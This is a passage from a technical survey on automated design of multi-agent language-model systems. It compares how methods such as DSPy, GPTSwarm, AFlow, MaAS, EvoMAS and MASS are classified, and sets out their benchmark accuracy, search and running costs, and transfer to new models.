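DSPy's entries depend on how much weight you give the ensemble, the only change to the program that Khattab and colleagues tried. Yue and colleagues class DSPy's graph as fixed, as does the survey by Madžar and Mekterović (2026). This is fair for most purposes, because DSPy could run five copies of the maths team and take a vote, but it could not cut the link from solver to summariser inside any of them. The entry for the base model is "Partly" because DSPy can fine-tune a small model for each module, but the developer still picks the model.

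The February 2025 lists put DyLAN under communication, but its optimiser chooses agents. It ranks the candidates and keeps the top $k$, where a person sets $k$. The links then follow automatically. If $\mathcal{V}'_t$ is the set of agents taking part in round $t$, Liu and colleagues define the links to the next round as

$$E_{t,t+1}=\mathcal{V}'_t\times\mathcal{V}'_{t+1},$$

which means that every agent still taking part reads every answer from the round before. When four agents answer in one round and two remain in the next, there are 4 × 2 = 8 links. GPTSwarm could delete any one of the eight, whereas DyLAN can only drop an agent and lose all of that agent's links together. This makes it closer to agent profiling than to link learning, except that it doesn't write the profiles. Its entry for tools is "Partly" because a candidate can come with tools, or can itself be a tool such as a code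 interpreter, so choosing the team also decides which tools the team has.

AgentVerse and EvoAgent raise a different problem, because a profile is itself prompt text. Both systems write new profiles but leave the surrounding prompt templates fixed. The table in the EvoFlow paper marks EvoAgent, but not AgentVerse, as optimising prompts. Elsewhere, the paper describes EvoAgent as doing only single-agent prompt optimisation, although the table also marks it as automating profiles.

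Later systems do not separate profiles from prompts in their notation. A basic node in EvoFlow consists of a model, a prompt and a temperature. An operator in MaAS consists of models, prompts and tools, and so does an agent in EvoMAS. "You are a strict examiner" and "Redo every calculation" would therefore both be part of the prompt. Prompt optimisation can also produce a profile, since EvoPrompt could evolve an instruction that begins "You are a strict examiner".

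Liu and colleagues also compare systems in a table, and they mark AgentVerse as lacking team optimisation even though its recruiter can replace the experts after a failed round. They object that the recruiter rebuilds the team without checking what the individual members can do. In both tables, the paper's own system is the only one credited with every feature. The columns are the features the new system offers, so the tables are a better guide to what it adds than to what its rivals do.

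Two crosses in the EvoFlow table are particularly hard to defend. EvoMAC has one under profiles, although its organiser creates a coding agent for each subtask. ADAS, Hu, Lu and Clune's method, has one under topology, although it writes whole agents as code and can therefore change the order and number of calls.

### Hand-made or automated?

Zhang and colleagues classify DyLAN and AgentVerse inconsistently in the MaAS paper. They first cite AgentVerse as an early system that relied on manual design, then list it with DyLAN among the efforts to automate design. In the experiments, they group both with the hand-crafted systems and AutoAgents with the automated ones. In the cost analysis, they again treat DyLAN as automated and report an optimisation run of 508 minutes.

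AgentVerse is hard to classify because its process is designed by hand but generates teams automatically. *EvoMAS* cites it as an example of a system whose architecture remains largely manual. AutoAgents works in much the same way, so it makes little sense to call one manual and the other automated.

The gap between the best hand-crafted system and MaAS's best automated rival depends on how DyLAN is labelled. Zhang and colleagues call DyLAN hand-crafted, and its average of 80.69% is the best of the six systems in that group. AFlow, the best of the automated rivals, averages 82.25%, which is 1.6 points higher. If DyLAN counted as automated, the best hand-crafted system would be LLM-Blender, at 79.68%, and the gap would be 2.6 points.

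### Rival classifications

In their March 2026 survey, Yue and colleagues ask when a system's structure is decided and how far it can change after that. The structure may be decided before deployment, just before a query runs, or while the query runs. At run time, a system may be unable to change its structure, or it may select parts of a fixed design, generate a new design, or edit the design during the work.

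For the maths team, selecting could mean skipping the checker on an easy sum. Generating could mean writing a new team for a geometry problem. Editing could mean adding a second checker after the solver and the first checker disagree. Following a rule written in advance, such as "if the calculator fails, try once more", doesn't count as a change, because the rule was already part of the design.

Madžar and Mekterović, in June 2026, instead sorted 33 methods along four axes:

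- The *target* is what the search changes, from a single instruction up to arbitrary code.
- The *search strategy* is how it proposes new candidates.
- The *representation* is how it writes a candidate down, for instance as text, a graph or code.
- The *feedback signal* is what it learns from.

This scheme is adapted from research on the automatic design of neural networks, where one axis, the search space, covers both target and representation. Here they are separate axes because they can vary independently. For example, one method might use code to represent only a set of prompts, while another might use it to represent a complete system.

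The next table compares the two surveys, leaving out representation and feedback. The survey by Yue and colleagues does not cover the four methods marked with an asterisk, so we applied its definitions to them.

| Method | When the structure is decided | Change at run time | What the search changes | How it searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoPrompt | Before deployment | None | Prompt | Evolution |
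| PromptBreeder* | Before deployment | None | Prompt and mutation-prompt | Evolution |
| DSPy | Before deployment | None | Instructions and demonstrations | Bootstrapping and random search |
| GPTSwarm* | Before deployment | None | Links and node prompts | Policy gradient |
| DyLAN | Before and during the query | Select | Team members and number of rounds | Peer ratings |
| AgentVerse* | Before and during the query | Edit | Not covered | Not covered |
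| EvoAgent* | During the query | Edit | Role descriptions | Evolution |
| ADAS | Before deployment | None | Code | A model adds to an archive |
| AFlow | Before deployment | None | Workflow as code | Tree search |
| MaAS | Just before the query runs | Generate | A distribution over designs | Policy gradient and written feedback |

The March classification is better for predicting how a system will behave in use. The three-way split groups GPTSwarm and G-Designer under communication, although GPTSwarm uses the same graph for every question and G-Designer draws a new one each time. A developer who wants to inspect a design before release, or cap the cost of a single query, needs to know this. The distinction also reveals an error in the EvoFlow paper, which cites EvoAgent as producing a fixed workflow. EvoAgent follows a fixed procedure, but it writes new experts for each request.

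Some of these classifications are arguable. MaAS builds each design from a fixed set of parts, which could equally count as selecting. Yue and colleagues also classify EvoMAS as a method that fixes its design before deployment and changes only the graph. The published version evolves a design for each query and also changes prompts, models and tools, so they may have worked from an earlier version. They describe their labels as lightweight aids for comparing borderline cases.

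The four axes are more useful than the three-way split to someone building an optimiser, because they separate what a method changes from how it searches. EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder and EvoAgent all use evolution, so an idea for keeping a population diverse might carry over from one to another, even though the three-way split puts EvoAgent in a different category. GPTSwarm and MaAS both use policy gradients, so both have to deal with noisy estimates. The feedback axis also shows what a method needs before it can start. GPTSwarm needs tasks it can score, whereas EvoAgent needs only a model to act as judge.

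The June survey has no axis for time and deals with optimisation at design time, so a developer learns less from it about behaviour on individual queries. Its entries also contain errors. Madžar and Mekterović include team topology in EvoAgent's target in their table, but in the text they correctly say that the topology stays unchanged, since each expert always answers the request and the model then merges the answer with the current result. They also list a task metric among DyLAN's feedback signals, although DyLAN selects its agents without an answer key.

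The three-way split is still the simplest quick guide to which part of a system a method was built to improve. It works worst for methods that change several parts at once.

### Four systems that cross the categories

ADAS searches over programs. In Hu, Lu and Clune's algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a language model acts as a "meta agent" and writes each new agent as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Madžar and Mekterović describe the loop:

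1. The archive starts with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, proposes an interesting new idea and writes the code for it.
3. It reviews its own proposal twice, checking whether the idea is really new.
4. The system runs the agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five rounds to repair it.
5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

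For the maths team, the meta agent could write a function that calls the solver five times, recomputes each result in Python and calls a judge only if the results differ. This program would set the prompts, roles, number of calls, links and tool use. Python can in principle express any workflow, but in practice the search reaches only the programs that the meta agent tends to write, as Madžar and Mekterović point out.

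AFlow also writes workflows as code but gives the optimiser ready-made operators, including Generate, Review, Revise, Ensemble and Test. It searches for workflows with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and spends more trials on the promising branches. The optimiser picks an existing workflow, usually a high-scoring one, and a language model changes its code after reading a log of which earlier changes helped. The system then runs the new workflow on validation questions and records the result in the tree. The search can rewrite a prompt in one step and insert a Review operator in the next. It ends with one workflow for the whole dataset. *EvoMAS* describes these workflows as static graphs without agent loops, which makes them unsuitable for tasks where an agent must react to tool outputs as it works.

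MaAS learns a distribution over designs and draws one for each query. Its "supernet" has four layers, and each layer assigns a probability to every operator on a menu that includes step-by-step reasoning, a debate and a ReAct loop. A small controller network scores the operators for the query, taking into account those chosen in earlier layers. It adds operators from the highest score down until their total passes 0.3, so if the top two score 0.22 and 0.15, both run, but a top operator that scores 0.45 runs alone. The menu also includes an early exit, which ends the design. On two easy questions in the paper, the controller chose the early exit at the second layer with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47.

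During training, MaAS draws four designs per question and gives design $k$ the weight

$$m_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i}-\lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the design gives the right answer and $C_k$ is its cost. Suppose two of the four designs are right, and these two use 1,000 and 3,000 of the 8,000 tokens that the four use together. With $\lambda=0.01$, the largest value in the paper, their weights are 0.4988 and 0.4963. The preference for the cheaper design is tiny, but it seems to add up over training, because removing the cost term made answers on HumanEval 37% more expensive.

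These weights only partly correct for noise, although Madžar and Mekterović argue that they supply the correction GPTSwarm's estimates lack. If all four designs succeed, each still gets a weight of about 0.25, so training reinforces whichever designs it happened to draw.

MaAS also improves its operators. A language model reads the results and suggests changes to an operator's prompt, temperature or internal steps. Removing this process lowered accuracy more than removing the early exit or the cost term did. A person still chooses the number of layers, the initial set of operators and the base model, but operators can be added after training. When Zhang and colleagues left the debate operator out of training and added it afterwards, the controller still used it at a sensible rate.

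EvoMAS changes the widest range of parts. It evolves whole team configurations, written as structured text instead of code. For each query, it works as follows:

1. A language model picks a few configurations from a pool and adapts them to the query.
2. The system runs them, and a model acting as judge scores the results.
3. The language model produces a new configuration from the records of these runs. Mutation changes one kind of component, such as the prompts or the links. Crossover takes all the links from one parent and mixes the prompts, models and tools of both.
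4. The system runs and scores the new configuration, then repeats step 3 a few times.
5. The best configuration answers the query and joins the pool, and a summary of what worked goes into a memory for later queries.

The records show which parts the language model changed on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. On ordinary reasoning tasks, 51% of the mutations changed a prompt, 28% a base model and 21% the links. On tasks that the system had to break into subtasks, changes to the links were the most common, at 42%. These figures count attempted changes, many of which may not have helped. But they suggest that the part most in need of work varies with the task, which is a disadvantage for any method that can change only one kind of part.

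### A larger search space is harder to search

Each added part multiplies the number of possible designs. For the maths team, ten candidate prompts per agent and the 64 possible graphs give 64,000 designs. A choice of three base models for each agent raises this to 1,728,000. Testing every design on 100 problems would take about 518 million model calls.

Madžar and Mekterović describe a tension between expressiveness and searchability, and they order the optimisation targets from prompts to arbitrary code. Targets closer to arbitrary code allow more designs but need more trials or stronger hints about where to look. When Zhang and colleagues reran earlier methods on GPT-4o mini for the MaAS paper, the agents that ADAS found averaged 75.1%, below the plain model's 77.5%, while AFlow, which has ready-made operators, averaged 82.3%. The comparison comes from a competing group, so it can't settle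 how well ADAS does with a generous budget.

Freedom to write code also produces designs that fail to run. *EvoMAS* reports that programs from MAS-GPT, a model trained to write multi-agent programs in one pass, ran on 71.5% of BBEH tasks but only 1.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of real software repairs. EvoMAS's configurations ran on 98.9% and 96.8%, respectively. This reliability comes with a narrower range of designs. For example, the links in a configuration can't form a loop, so a checker can't send its report back to the solver.

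Most of these systems also reduce the search by starting from human ideas. AFlow and MaAS start with predefined operators, and EvoMAS starts with a pool of published designs such as peer review and debate. On a smaller version of BBEH, EvoMAS scored 47.6% with this pool and 33.5% with an empty one, both after five steps of evolution. The paper reports a gain of 15.6 points, but that compares the full pool after three steps with the empty pool after five. The gain is 14.1 points when both run for five steps, so much of the result still depends on existing human designs.

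Searching in stages also cuts the number of trials. MASS (Zhou et al.) first tunes the prompts of small building blocks, then chooses how to connect the blocks, and finally tunes the prompts of the whole system again. If the maths team's prompts were changed one at a time, these stages would take 30, 64 and 30 trials, for a total of 124 designs instead of 64,000. However, an early choice can rule out a better combination. For example, a graph that needs a different checker prompt may be rejected in the second stage because the current prompt suits another graph.

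Yue and colleagues recommend allowing only as much freedom as the task requires. A developer would start with a fixed pipeline, tune its prompts and read the records of failed runs before searching over structure. If queries differ mainly in difficulty, selecting parts of a fixed design is usually enough. Generating a new design makes sense when queries need different kinds of team, and editing the design during the run when the work reveals something that could not have been planned for.

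The pencil problem shows why reading the records comes first. If the checker has found the mistake, a new rule in the summariser's prompt may be enough, but if the team had no checker, the search would need to be able to add an agent.

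## Accuracy gained and money spent

Published scores are hard to compare because each method's paper uses a different base model and different questions, and compares against different systems. One test avoids most of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues introduced MaAS in February 2025, they ran it and 14 other systems on the same base model, GPT-4o mini. They used five benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of the hardest MATH problems, MultiArith (easy arithmetic word problems), HumanEval and MBPP (short Python tasks). They used a fifth of each benchmark for training and tested every system on the rest.

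### One model, five benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the plain model and nine of the systems. The AgentSquare method searches for the best design of a single agent.

| System | GSM8K | MATH | MultiArith | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 87.45 | 46.29 | 96.85 | 87.08 | 71.83 | 77.90 |
| AutoAgents | 87.69 | 45.32 | 96.42 | 87.64 | 71.95 | 77.80 |
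| Five answers and a majority vote | 87.57 | 47.91 | 96.58 | 88.60 | 73.60 | 78.85 |
| Debate between five agents | 89.47 | 48.54 | 97.33 | 88.68 | 70.29 | 78.86 |
| AgentVerse | 89.91 | 47.35 | 97.50 | 89.29 | 74.28 | 79.67 |
| GPTSwarm | 89.14 | 47.88 | 96.79 | 89.32 | 77.43 | 80.11 |
| AgentSquare | 87.62 | 48.51 | 97.77 | 89.08 | 78.46 | 80.29 |
| DyLAN | 89.98 | 48.63 | 97.12 | 90.42 | 77.30 | 80.69 |
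| AFlow | 91.16 | 51.28 | 96.22 | 90.93 | 81.67 | 82.25 |
| MaAS | 92.30 | 51.82 | 98.80 | 92.85 | 82.17 | 83.59 |

The published average for the plain model is 77.50, but its five scores average 77.90. With the corrected figure, AutoAgents falls just below the plain model instead of just above it.

The gains in accuracy are modest. On average, DyLAN scores 2.8 points higher than the plain model and GPTSwarm scores 2.2 points higher, while asking the model five times and taking the majority answer adds almost a point. The test sets have between 131 and 1,055 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and GPTSwarm's 1.3-point lead over voting could be chance. On MATH, voting scored 47.91% and GPTSwarm 47.88%, or about 233 of 486 problems each. Half of GPTSwarm's total gain over the plain model comes from MBPP.

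Zhang and colleagues' test is not neutral, because they built the winning system. They ran most rival systems with the original settings, which the designers had chosen for older models. They also had only GPT-4o mini write AFlow's workflows, although AFlow's designers had used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may have hurt AFlow, because Zhou and colleagues found that AFlow's instructions to its optimiser worked properly only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test left out DSPy, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder and EvoAgent, so it included no pure prompt optimiser.

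EvoFlow, by Zhang and colleagues, includes a second table that reprints these scores for the same competing systems and adds a sixth benchmark, ALFWorld. Because the scores are reprinted, they do not replicate the earlier results.

### What the gains cost on MATH

Zhang and colleagues also counted tokens and dollars on MATH, with 119 training problems and 486 test problems. A designed system costs money once, for the search, and then again for every question. Suppose the search costs $D$, one pass over the test set with the finished system costs $r_1$, and one pass with a hand-designed rival costs $r_0$. The search has paid for itself after

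$$n=\frac{D}{r_0-r_1}$$

passes. The natural rival is the five-agent debate, which needs no search and scores about the same as GPTSwarm and DyLAN. It costs $6.76 per pass. GPTSwarm breaks even after 7.02 / (6.76 − 0.93) = 1.2 passes, or about 590 questions, and DyLAN after 13.01 / (6.76 − 2.89) = 3.4 passes, or about 1,630 questions.

| System | Search ($) | One pass ($) | Accuracy (%) | Passes to break even, debate at $6.76 | Passes to break even, debate at $3.53 |
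| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 0 | 6.76 | 48.54 | | |
| GPTSwarm | 7.02 | 0.93 | 47.88 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| DyLAN | 13.01 | 2.89 | 48.63 | 3.4 | 20 |
| AFlow | 22.50 | 1.66 | 51.28 | 4.4 | 12 |
| MaAS | 3.38 | 0.42 | 51.82 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The last column is there because the printed price of the debate is probably wrong. The debating agents are listed as reading 3.3 million tokens and writing 10.5 million. Every other multi-agent system in the comparison read more than it wrote, and a debate should too, because in the second round each agent reads the others' answers. If the two counts were swapped, the agents wrote about 670 tokens per answer, and the amount they read fits five agents each reading five such answers. Written tokens cost four times as much as read ones, so the corrected price is $3.53. At that price GPTSwarm needs about 1,300 questions to break even and DyLAN nearly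 10,000.

Voting is even harder to beat on price. The comparison doesn't include voting's cost, but generating five 670-token answers to each of 486 problems would cost about $1 per pass. GPTSwarm has the same accuracy and costs $0.93 per pass, so it would take dozens of passes to recover its $7.02.

DyLAN's training cost looks too high for a different reason. It was 11 cents per training problem, about 18 times the 0.6 cents for an ordinary test problem. DyLAN's selection should need only one trial run, and Liu and colleagues skipped it on MATH. DyLAN would therefore probably break even sooner than the table shows.

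The prices in MaAS's own row also don't match its token counts. Every other price in the comparison matches a rate of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At that rate, MaAS's token counts come to $1.89 for the search and $0.71 per pass, not the listed $3.38 and $0.42. MaAS is still the cheapest system in the table, but its running cost is 43% of AFlow's instead of the advertised 25%.

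### Three prices for AFlow

The MaAS paper reports that AFlow's search on MATH cost $22.50 with GPT-4o mini. The EvoFlow paper reports $1.22 with Qwen-2.5-72b, though its introduction gives $1.23. The price of the model can't account for this 18-fold gap, since DyLAN's search cost nearly the same with both models, $13.01 and $12.85.

The size of the search is a better explanation. In the MaAS comparison, AFlow's search used 63 million tokens over 20 rounds with 119 training problems, or about 26,000 tokens per problem per round. The finished workflow uses about 9,600 tokens per problem, so this is consistent with a search that tests each candidate several times. At the per-token price of EvoFlow's test runs, $1.22 buys about 4 million tokens, or 1,700 per problem per round, although the finished Qwen workflow uses almost 18,000 per problem. A full search could hardly cost so little unless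 nearly all its candidates were tiny. The $1.22 search may have tested fewer candidates, or tested each on fewer problems, but neither paper explains the difference.

A third figure supports the larger one. Zhou and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds, with five tests per round on 60 validation problems, making 6,000 runs in total. The search used 19 million tokens, or about 3,200 per run, which is close to the 4,000 of their finished workflow. The search cost less, at $3.89, because the validation set was smaller and the model was cheaper.

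A published search cost is therefore hard to interpret without the number of validation questions and the number of times the optimiser tested each candidate. AFlow's search would pay for itself within one pass over the test set if it cost $1.22, but at $22.50 it needs between 4 and 12 passes.

### MASS: prompts, then the graph, then prompts again

None of this shows whether the money is better spent on the graph or on the prompts. Zhou and colleagues presented MASS (Multi-Agent System Search) at ICLR in 2026. It tunes both, and their experiments measure each stage separately. MASS builds systems out of *blocks*, small groups of agents with one function, such as several solvers and a vote, a solver and a critic, or a debate. Some tasks also use a block that summarises long documents or one that runs code.

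1. **Prompts within each block.** MIPRO, the DSPy optimiser, first tunes the prompt of a single agent. With that prompt in place, it tunes each block at its smallest size. The smallest debate, for instance, has two solvers and one agent that reads their answers and gives an updated one.
2. **The graph.** MASS compares each block with the single agent and drops most of the unhelpful ones. It then draws 10 designs of at most 10 agents from the remaining blocks, runs each three times on the validation questions and keeps the best.
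3. **All prompts together.** MIPRO tunes the prompts of the winning design as one system.

To decide which blocks to drop, MASS divides each block's validation score by the single agent's score to get its influence $I_i$, and keeps the block for a given draw with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{I_i/0.05}}{\sum_j e^{I_j/0.05}}.$$

Suppose the tuned solver of the maths team gets 80% right, a debate block 84%, a voting block 82% and a critic block 78%. Dividing each block's accuracy by the solver's gives influences of 1.05, 1.025 and 0.975, and the corresponding selection probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The critic can still be selected, but most of the 10 designs the search tries leave it out. The order of the blocks is fixed, which limits the number of possible designs.

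Zhou and colleagues tested MASS on eight tasks in maths, reading, questions about long documents, and coding. The next table shows the accuracy after each stage with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its averages are the means of the eight task scores and differ from the averages printed in the paper by up to half a point.

| Stage | Average (%) | MATH (%) | MBPP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent, starting prompt | 63.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
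| Single agent, tuned prompt | 68.0 | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Best block, tuned prompts | 74.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Best graph of tuned blocks | 77.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| All prompts tuned together | 78.8 | 84.7 | 86.5 |

The whole procedure gains 15.3 points. Tuning prompts without changing the structure (the second and last rows) adds 5.9 of these, and searching for a graph adds 3.2. The remaining 6.2 come from the best block, which has more agents as well as better prompts. Prompt tuning clearly contributes more than graph search here, but its exact share can't be calculated from the table.

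The balance also depends on the task. On MATH, a better prompt for one agent accounted for 17 of the 22 points gained. On MBPP, the same tuning lowered the score slightly, and the large gain came from a block that runs the code against test cases and revises it.

For MATH, the winning design was nine solvers and a vote. Zhou and colleagues also tested this design with ordinary prompts, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The ordinary version scored 77.3% and the tuned one 84.7%. A single tuned solver scored 79.3%, more than nine untuned ones. The MATH test had only 100 problems, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence, but the 7.4-point gap between the two nine-solver versions is harder to dismiss.

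MASS was also tested with different prompt optimisers, using the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. Step-by-step reasoning alone scored 66.7%. MASS reached 73.3% with APE, which tunes only instructions, 78.2% with DSPy's bootstrapped demonstrations, and 81.0% with MIPRO, which tunes both instructions and demonstrations.

### MASS against GPTSwarm

Zhou and colleagues then compared MASS with GPTSwarm, which in this set-up learned only which agents to connect. The first column of scores is for a single agent reasoning step by step.

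| Model and task | One agent (%) | GPTSwarm (%) | MASS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 71.7 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HumanEval | 86.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 66.7 | 61.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, HumanEval | 75.7 | 73.0 | 84.7 |

They conclude that graph optimisation mainly makes a fully connected team cheaper by removing links, and that prompt optimisation improves accuracy more. GPTSwarm scored below a single agent in three of the four cases, a worse result than in the MaAS test. The comparison gives no token counts for GPTSwarm, but the MATH prices above support the conclusion about cost, because GPTSwarm had almost the same accuracy as a debate at a small fraction of the cost.

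MaAS's experiments show the same division. When Zhang and colleagues switched off operator rewriting, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, erasing most of MaAS's gain over the plain model. Removing the early exit, which only changes the structure for easy questions, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and raised the price per question by 21%.

Evidence from newer models is less one-sided. In October 2026, *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* analysed 28,568 workflows that AFlow generated for 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano as the agents. Workflows with longer, more specific prompts scored a median of 0.118 higher on unseen searches, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workflows whose agents take turns adding to one shared document scored 0.135 higher than other workflows. Starting with isolated solvers and one aggregator, a structure much like the best design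 MASS found for MATH, lowered scores by 0.045.

Prompts and structure mattered about equally there. The puzzles involve keeping track of many constraints, which may be why a shared document helps more than it would on a word problem. These results are also correlations across workflows that AFlow wrote. A good round of search may improve the prompts and the structure at once, so prompt length may only be a sign of a better workflow. MAS-PromptBench gives a further reason for caution, since prompt tuning did little for whole multi-agent teams on average.

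With Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, MASS scored 81.0% and a hand-designed debate scored 71.7%. MASS cost $5.09 for the search and $0.0014 per question, while the debate cost $0.0012 per question, so MASS would never recover the cost of its search at those prices. Over 1,000 questions, MASS would cost $5.29 more and give about 93 more right answers, at nearly 6 cents each. Over 10,000 questions, each extra right answer would cost less than 1 cent.

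### One agent with the same budget

A single agent can make as many model calls as a team of agents. The simplest way is to ask it for several answers and take a vote. The table compares the average scores of this method and of agent debate on each test.

| Base model | Benchmarks | One step-by-step answer (%) | Several answers and a vote (%) | Debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
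| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 4 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 80.1 |

The first row comes from the MaAS test, where the vote used five answers and the debate up to ten. The next four come from Zhou and colleagues, who gave the two methods closer budgets, with nine answers for the vote and ten calls for the debate. The last comes from the 2026 rerun in which Wu and colleagues tested their system DMoA.

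With GPT-4o mini, the debate was no more accurate than the vote, despite using up to twice as many calls. With the two Gemini models it was two points more accurate, mostly because it led by four to six points on questions that need facts from several long documents. On the other tasks the two methods were nearly level. With Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, the debate used about twice as many tokens per question as the vote (9,000 against 4,550) but cost only a fifth more, because most of the extra tokens were cheaper input tokens.

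Voting did worst with gpt-oss-120b, mainly on code and medical diagnosis. Three of the nine benchmarks (HumanEval, a data-science coding test and a diagnosis test) account for three quarters of the debate's lead. A majority vote is a poor way to combine programs, so this lead may be due as much to the weakness of voting as to the strength of debate. In the same rerun, GPTSwarm and AFlow beat the debate by only 1.4 and 1.2 points, and the debate needed no training.

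A well-designed single agent can also rival several connected agents. AgentSquare, which designs single agents, averaged 80.3% in the MaAS test, between GPTSwarm and DyLAN, and matched both on MATH for slightly less than the $0.42 that MaAS cost to run. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured a larger difference. AgentSquare scored 66.4%, against 59.2% for AFlow, about 53% for DyLAN and GPTSwarm, and 38.7% for the plain model. Only EvoFlow, Zhang and colleagues' own system, did better, at 68.6%.

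*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* compares workflows of the two small models with a single call to the larger GPT-5.4. On a navigation puzzle written in ordinary language, the workflows averaged 89% correct and GPT-5.4 got 10%. On magic squares, the figures were 36% and 3%. The comparison is unequal because the workflows could make up to 20 calls, while GPT-5.4 had one call and no chance to revise. An equal test would have let GPT-5.4 work on the puzzle until it had spent as much as the workflows.

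### When several agents help

Advocates of multi-agent systems answer these results partly by arguing that most of the failing teams had badly written prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore tuned the single agent first, then measured what more agents added. On three sets of questions over long documents, the best graph of agents beat the tuned single agent by 5.5, 8.6 and 11.3 points. The gain was 3.7 points on MATH and 18 on MBPP, where the extra agents included one that acted on real test results. Adding more untuned agents soon stopped helping.

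Zhang and colleagues attribute the cost problem to fixed teams, which spend as much on an easy sum as on a hard proof. MaAS's early exits help keep its cost below AFlow's. Wu and colleagues also object to choosing the team before the work starts, because a problem may turn out to need a specialist only at the third step. DMoA's gains over the plain model were largest on the hardest tasks, at 26 points on data-science code and 27 on diagnosis, compared with 6 on easy arithmetic. However, the plain model already scored 93% on easy arithmetic, which left less room to improve.

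A team can also use several base models, which one agent can't do. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' EvoFlow scored 72.9% using four open models, the best of which scored 63.8% alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 70.2%. EvoFlow's search and test run together cost $0.97, while o1-preview's test run cost $7.84. The best AFlow workflow using only one of the open models scored 66.4%, so mixing models probably helped. The experiment doesn't include a simple vote among the four models, which would have shown how much the search added beyond combining them.

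The gain also depends on how good the base model already is. The next table combines the MaAS and EvoFlow tests on MATH. It shows the accuracy of five base models alone, and the points that DyLAN and AFlow added.

| Base model | Alone (%) | Gain from DyLAN | Gain from AFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes-3-70b | 22.6 | +7.5 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 31.9 | +6.3 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 41.2 | +5.0 | +7.5 |
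| GPT-4o mini | 46.3 | +2.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 63.8 | +0.4 | +2.6 |

DyLAN's gain shrinks steadily as the base model improves, and AFlow's gain also shrinks, though less consistently. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, and the remaining errors are more likely to be shared by every copy of the model. With Qwen, DyLAN gains 0.4 points and costs $12.85 to design and $4.02 per pass over the test set.

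The pattern doesn't hold for MBPP, where Qwen gained more from both methods than the weaker models did, including 11.1 points from AFlow. Program tests give a team information that the base model lacks, however strong it is. In the maths example, a checker with a calculator also adds such information, unlike a second copy of the solver.

There was another large gap on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where GPT-4o mini alone scored 4.7%, GPTSwarm 16.3% and MaAS 20.7%. Much of that gain probably comes from tools, since a model without web access or file tools can answer few of the questions. Tools alone don't guarantee a large gain, though, as AFlow reached only 8.0% and AutoAgents 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these low scores to searching for one workflow for tasks as different as reading files and browsing the web.

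### What carries over to a new model

If a design stops working when the provider retires its base model, it has to recover its cost before then. The best evidence that designs can survive a change of model comes from MaAS, which Zhang and colleagues trained with GPT-4o mini and then ran unchanged on two other models.

| Base model | HumanEval alone (%) | HumanEval with MaAS (%) | MATH alone (%) | MATH with MaAS (%) |
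| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.1 | 92.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 85.6 | 90.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 80.1 | 85.3 | 31.9 | 43.0 |

The gains are about as large as on the original model, except for Llama on MATH, where they are twice as large. On Qwen, the transferred design scored 69.4%, compared with 66.4% for AFlow workflows that the EvoFlow team had searched for on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues didn't train MaAS separately for each model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a new search on each model would have added.

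Hand-written prompts fared much worse in the MASS experiments, where Zhou and colleagues wrote their agents' prompts for Gemini and reused them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debate between agents scored 45.0% on MATH, against 57.3% for one step-by-step answer, and 26.6% against 55.5% on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. On MBPP, debate scored 0.0% in all three runs, while the single agent scored 67.5%. Since the single agent's score shows that Claude could write the programs, the debate's zero suggests that its final answers were in a form the grader couldn't read.

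Running MASS again with Claude recovered most of the lost accuracy. The average over six tasks rose to 72.4%, compared with about 61% for a single step-by-step answer. But this required a new search on Claude, so it doesn't support moving the old design to a new model. On MBPP, the new search recovered only to 68.8%, slightly below the 69.2% from an ordinary majority vote.

Optimisers can also depend on a particular model. AFlow's instructions for its optimiser didn't carry over from Claude to Gemini, so Zhou and colleagues had to keep Claude as the optimiser while Gemini ran the workflows. Some workflows ran scripts that never finished on MBPP, so AFlow has no score on that benchmark.

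### What carries over to a new task

Zhang and colleagues also trained three methods on one benchmark and tested them on another. These are the scores on MATH, where the plain model gets 46.3%.

| Method | Trained on MATH (%) | Trained on GSM8K (%) | Trained on HumanEval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
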